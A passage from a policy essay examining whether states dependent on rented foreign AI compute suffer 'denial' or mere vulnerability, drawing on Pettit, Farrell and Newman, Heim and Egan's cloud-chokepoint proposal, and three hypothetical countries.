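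A large market can also regulate AI providers without hosting much compute. The EU can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to change ChatGPT by acting against the company. A provider might leave a small country that tried the same.

These losses do not amount to a denial of AI. A state that buys AI services doesn't learn to build them by doing so, but the provider hasn't denied it anything. The complaint is stronger when a state tries to build its own AI industry and is refused the chips it needs, as excluded states are. Chip restrictions deny them the chance to build that industry at scale, and cheap access to foreign models doesn't replace that chance.

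### Why dependence may not be denial

Every country depends on imports, so the word "denial" would be useless if it covered all dependence. Many countries could not feed themselves or make their own antibiotics, but few people would say that foreign farmers have denied them food. Even the United States depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture Nvidia's chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

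Owning chips doesn't end dependence either. A government that buys a national AI data centre will still need Nvidia's software and replacement chips.

These are good objections to the claim that all dependence is denial, but they leave out two differences. First, a country can store grain and medicines, but a supplier of AI can stop the service between one request and the next. Second, a country that imports AI because it is cheap can start building its own capacity if the supplier becomes unreasonable, and the supplier knows this. An excluded state doesn't have that alternative, because the restriction has taken it away. The restriction therefore makes existing dependence more dangerous, even if the service doesn't change.

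Dependence can also be mutual. According to Farrell and Newman, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several possible hubs, that gaps between them tend to fill in, and that states which depend on each other are less likely to harm each other. AI supply chains offer some support for this. China mines 60% to 70% of the world's rare earths and processes nearly 90%, according to ORF Middle East (2026). It also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. When China began requiring licences for some rare-earth exports in April 2025, several foreign carmakers soon had to halt production.

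Mutual dependence protects China fairly well, since China can threaten to stop supplying gallium, but it does little for a country like Saint Lucia, which has nothing the supplier urgently needs. Farrell and Newman also think network hubs tend to strengthen, at least in the short and medium term, and dispute the claim that networks become more equal over time.

The most promising objection comes from Pettit's own theory, which condemns only arbitrary power. A court can fine a person without dominating them, because it applies public rules that citizens control. Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test", under which a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they can see an unwelcome decision as bad luck under a system they share in running, and not as the act of a hostile will. By analogy, a supplier would have much less arbitrary power over its customers if it could stop a service only under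 published rules, and had to give reasons and allow an independent appeal.

American export controls meet this standard better for Americans than for foreigners. American voters elect the Congress that can change the controls, but a ministry in Nairobi has no vote. Even Anthropic, an American company, had no public hearing before the June order took effect. A foreign customer may be able to sue, but the judge would consider whether the department had obeyed American law, not whether it had treated the customer's country fairly.

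Pettit allows that a state can accept limits by treaty without losing its freedom, because it has endorsed them itself. This makes a treaty the obvious remedy, but the endorsement means less if the state's only alternative was to have no AI.

### Why some experts prefer renting to selling

In December 2023, Heim and Egan advised the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on whether to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, they compared selling chips with renting them out and concluded that renting gives the supplier's side far more precise control. The first three columns of the table follow their comparison, and the last adds how each kind of control can affect a customer.

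| What the supplier's side may want to control | After selling chips | While renting out compute | What this can mean for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | Only where the chips first go, not where buyers resell them | Providers can block a country | Everyone in the country can lose the service together |
| Who the users are | Only the first buyer | Providers can keep checking identities | A hospital has to keep proving who it is |
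| What the users do | Nothing | Providers can see how much compute each customer uses | A foreign company knows how much work a ministry is doing |
| Whether use continues | Nothing | Providers can limit or stop it at any time | The service may end without warning |

Heim and Egan call the cloud "a useful chokepoint for strategic oversight and control" and mean it as a recommendation, while Farrell and Newman use almost the same word to describe a danger. The same ability to stop the service reassures the supplier's government and worries the customer's, so the disagreement is not about how the technology works.

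Heim and Egan's proposal was fairly mild. They advised against cutting off whole countries at that stage and wanted to stop large-scale use only by organisations on an American blacklist. Identity checks would begin at 10²⁶ operations, far more than any hospital would use. A training run of that size would have cost at least $350 million on rented chips at the time. Providers would rely on billing records and similar measures and would not read customers' data, but they would report twice a year how much compute each region was using. Heim and Egan also warned that a blanket ban would push customers towards other suppliers and encourage China to build its own chips.

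They also argued for keeping access open because the United States could lose intelligence and leverage over its adversaries if restrictions were too broad. This reason is less comforting for customers, since it means that an adversary renting American chips is useful to the American government partly because it is exposed to surveillance and pressure.

A supplier can defend revocable access by saying that the realistic alternative is no access, because a government might not allow a service it could never stop. This probably explains why China could for years rent chips it was forbidden to buy. But the supplier still keeps a power the customer would rather it did not have. The argument is a reason to accept dependence as the better of two bad options, but it does not make dependence equivalent to owning chips.

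This control has since proved flexible. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s. Less than three years later, the November 2026 rule set its licence threshold for Chinese companies at about 760 H100s. Customers who had planned around the looser policy had no say in the change.

Keeping this power may also harm suppliers, who would lose it if enough customers left. Reiners (2026) says in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief suspension in June increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

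### Three invented states

Three hypothetical countries, Aldova, Brenia and Corvia, cannot buy advanced chips. Their hospitals and tax offices use foreign AI every day. The service is equally good and cheap in all three, and nobody has ever interrupted it.

Aldova buys from American, Chinese and European companies, and its software can switch between them within days. Aldova would lose little if the US government threatened to cut it off, but American companies would lose business to their rivals. Its position is best described as mild vulnerability.

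Real countries do seem to gain some freedom from such rivalry. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, studied who owns the large cloud data centres outside the United States and mainland China. In October 2023 they counted 316 availability zones (separate units of a company's cloud) in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 of them and Chinese companies owned 97. They then tested whether trade and security ties could explain the pattern.

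Countries that imported more from the United States or China tended to host more of that power's clouds. Countries that had been in military disputes with either power tended to host fewer of its clouds, even after allowing for trade. Taiwan, for example, imported much more from China than from the United States but hosted only American clouds. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that governments outside the two powers have a choice they lacked when there was only one set of hubs. The evidence is modest, since it comes from 37 places at one point in time, and the associations were no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for other differences between countries. The data also cover cloud computing in general, so they may overstate the choice available in AI.

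Aldova's safety depends on its suppliers remaining rivals. An international agreement to restrict chips, of the kind that Belfield and others propose for safety reasons, would bring the suppliers' governments together. The agreement might cover only chips, but having coordinated once, the governments could later do the same for services. The more complete the agreement, the less Aldova could rely on playing one supplier against another.

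Brenia has only one supplier, whose government has promised by treaty never to cut off models of a certain class, except for a brief emergency stop. The stop lapses unless an independent panel, which Brenia helped to appoint, confirms the danger. A small reserve of chips inside Brenia can keep urgent services running in the meantime.

Brenia is also vulnerable, more seriously than Aldova, because the supplier could break its promise, as the United States did with India's nuclear fuel. But "denial" would be the wrong word for Brenia's everyday use of AI, because it has accepted the limits, can appeal, and has some time to react if the supplier cheats. If the treaty had no panel and no reserve, Brenia would be only a little better off than a country with no treaty.

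Corvia relies on a single supplier that has not guaranteed continued access and would hardly notice losing Corvia's business. If the supplier cut it off, Corvia could not appeal, switch to another provider or build its own compute. Its patients are getting good care today, so nobody has denied them AI. But others have denied Corvia a secure supply, because they have blocked the most obvious way to get one and offered no substitute.

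"Denial" fits Corvia's dependence on foreign providers if someone else has deliberately removed the alternatives. If Corvia could buy chips and had never tried to, "vulnerability" would be more exact, and its government would share much of the blame.

Each description calls for a different justification. A supplier that leaves Aldova vulnerable owes it fairly little, mainly clear rules and enough notice to move its work elsewhere. Aldova also has duties, such as keeping its software easy to transfer. Brenia can demand more, including evidence for the panel to examine and, if the panel finds no danger, a prompt restoration of the service.

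In Corvia's case, the governments restricting chips have to defend the restriction itself. They should be able to show that chips in Corvia would create a grave danger, and that a narrower measure, such as a cap or inspections, would not prevent it. They should also lift the restriction when the danger passes. They might well meet this standard for a cluster of 50,000 H100s in a hostile country, but it would be much harder to meet for the roughly 2,000 H100s that ten ministries need for ordinary office work, because so few chips are too slow for frontier training.

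If Corvia's government is dangerous enough, denying it even those chips may be right. The restricting governments would then have to argue that the danger outweighs what Corvia's hospitals lose, because they could no longer say that the hospitals lose almost nothing.
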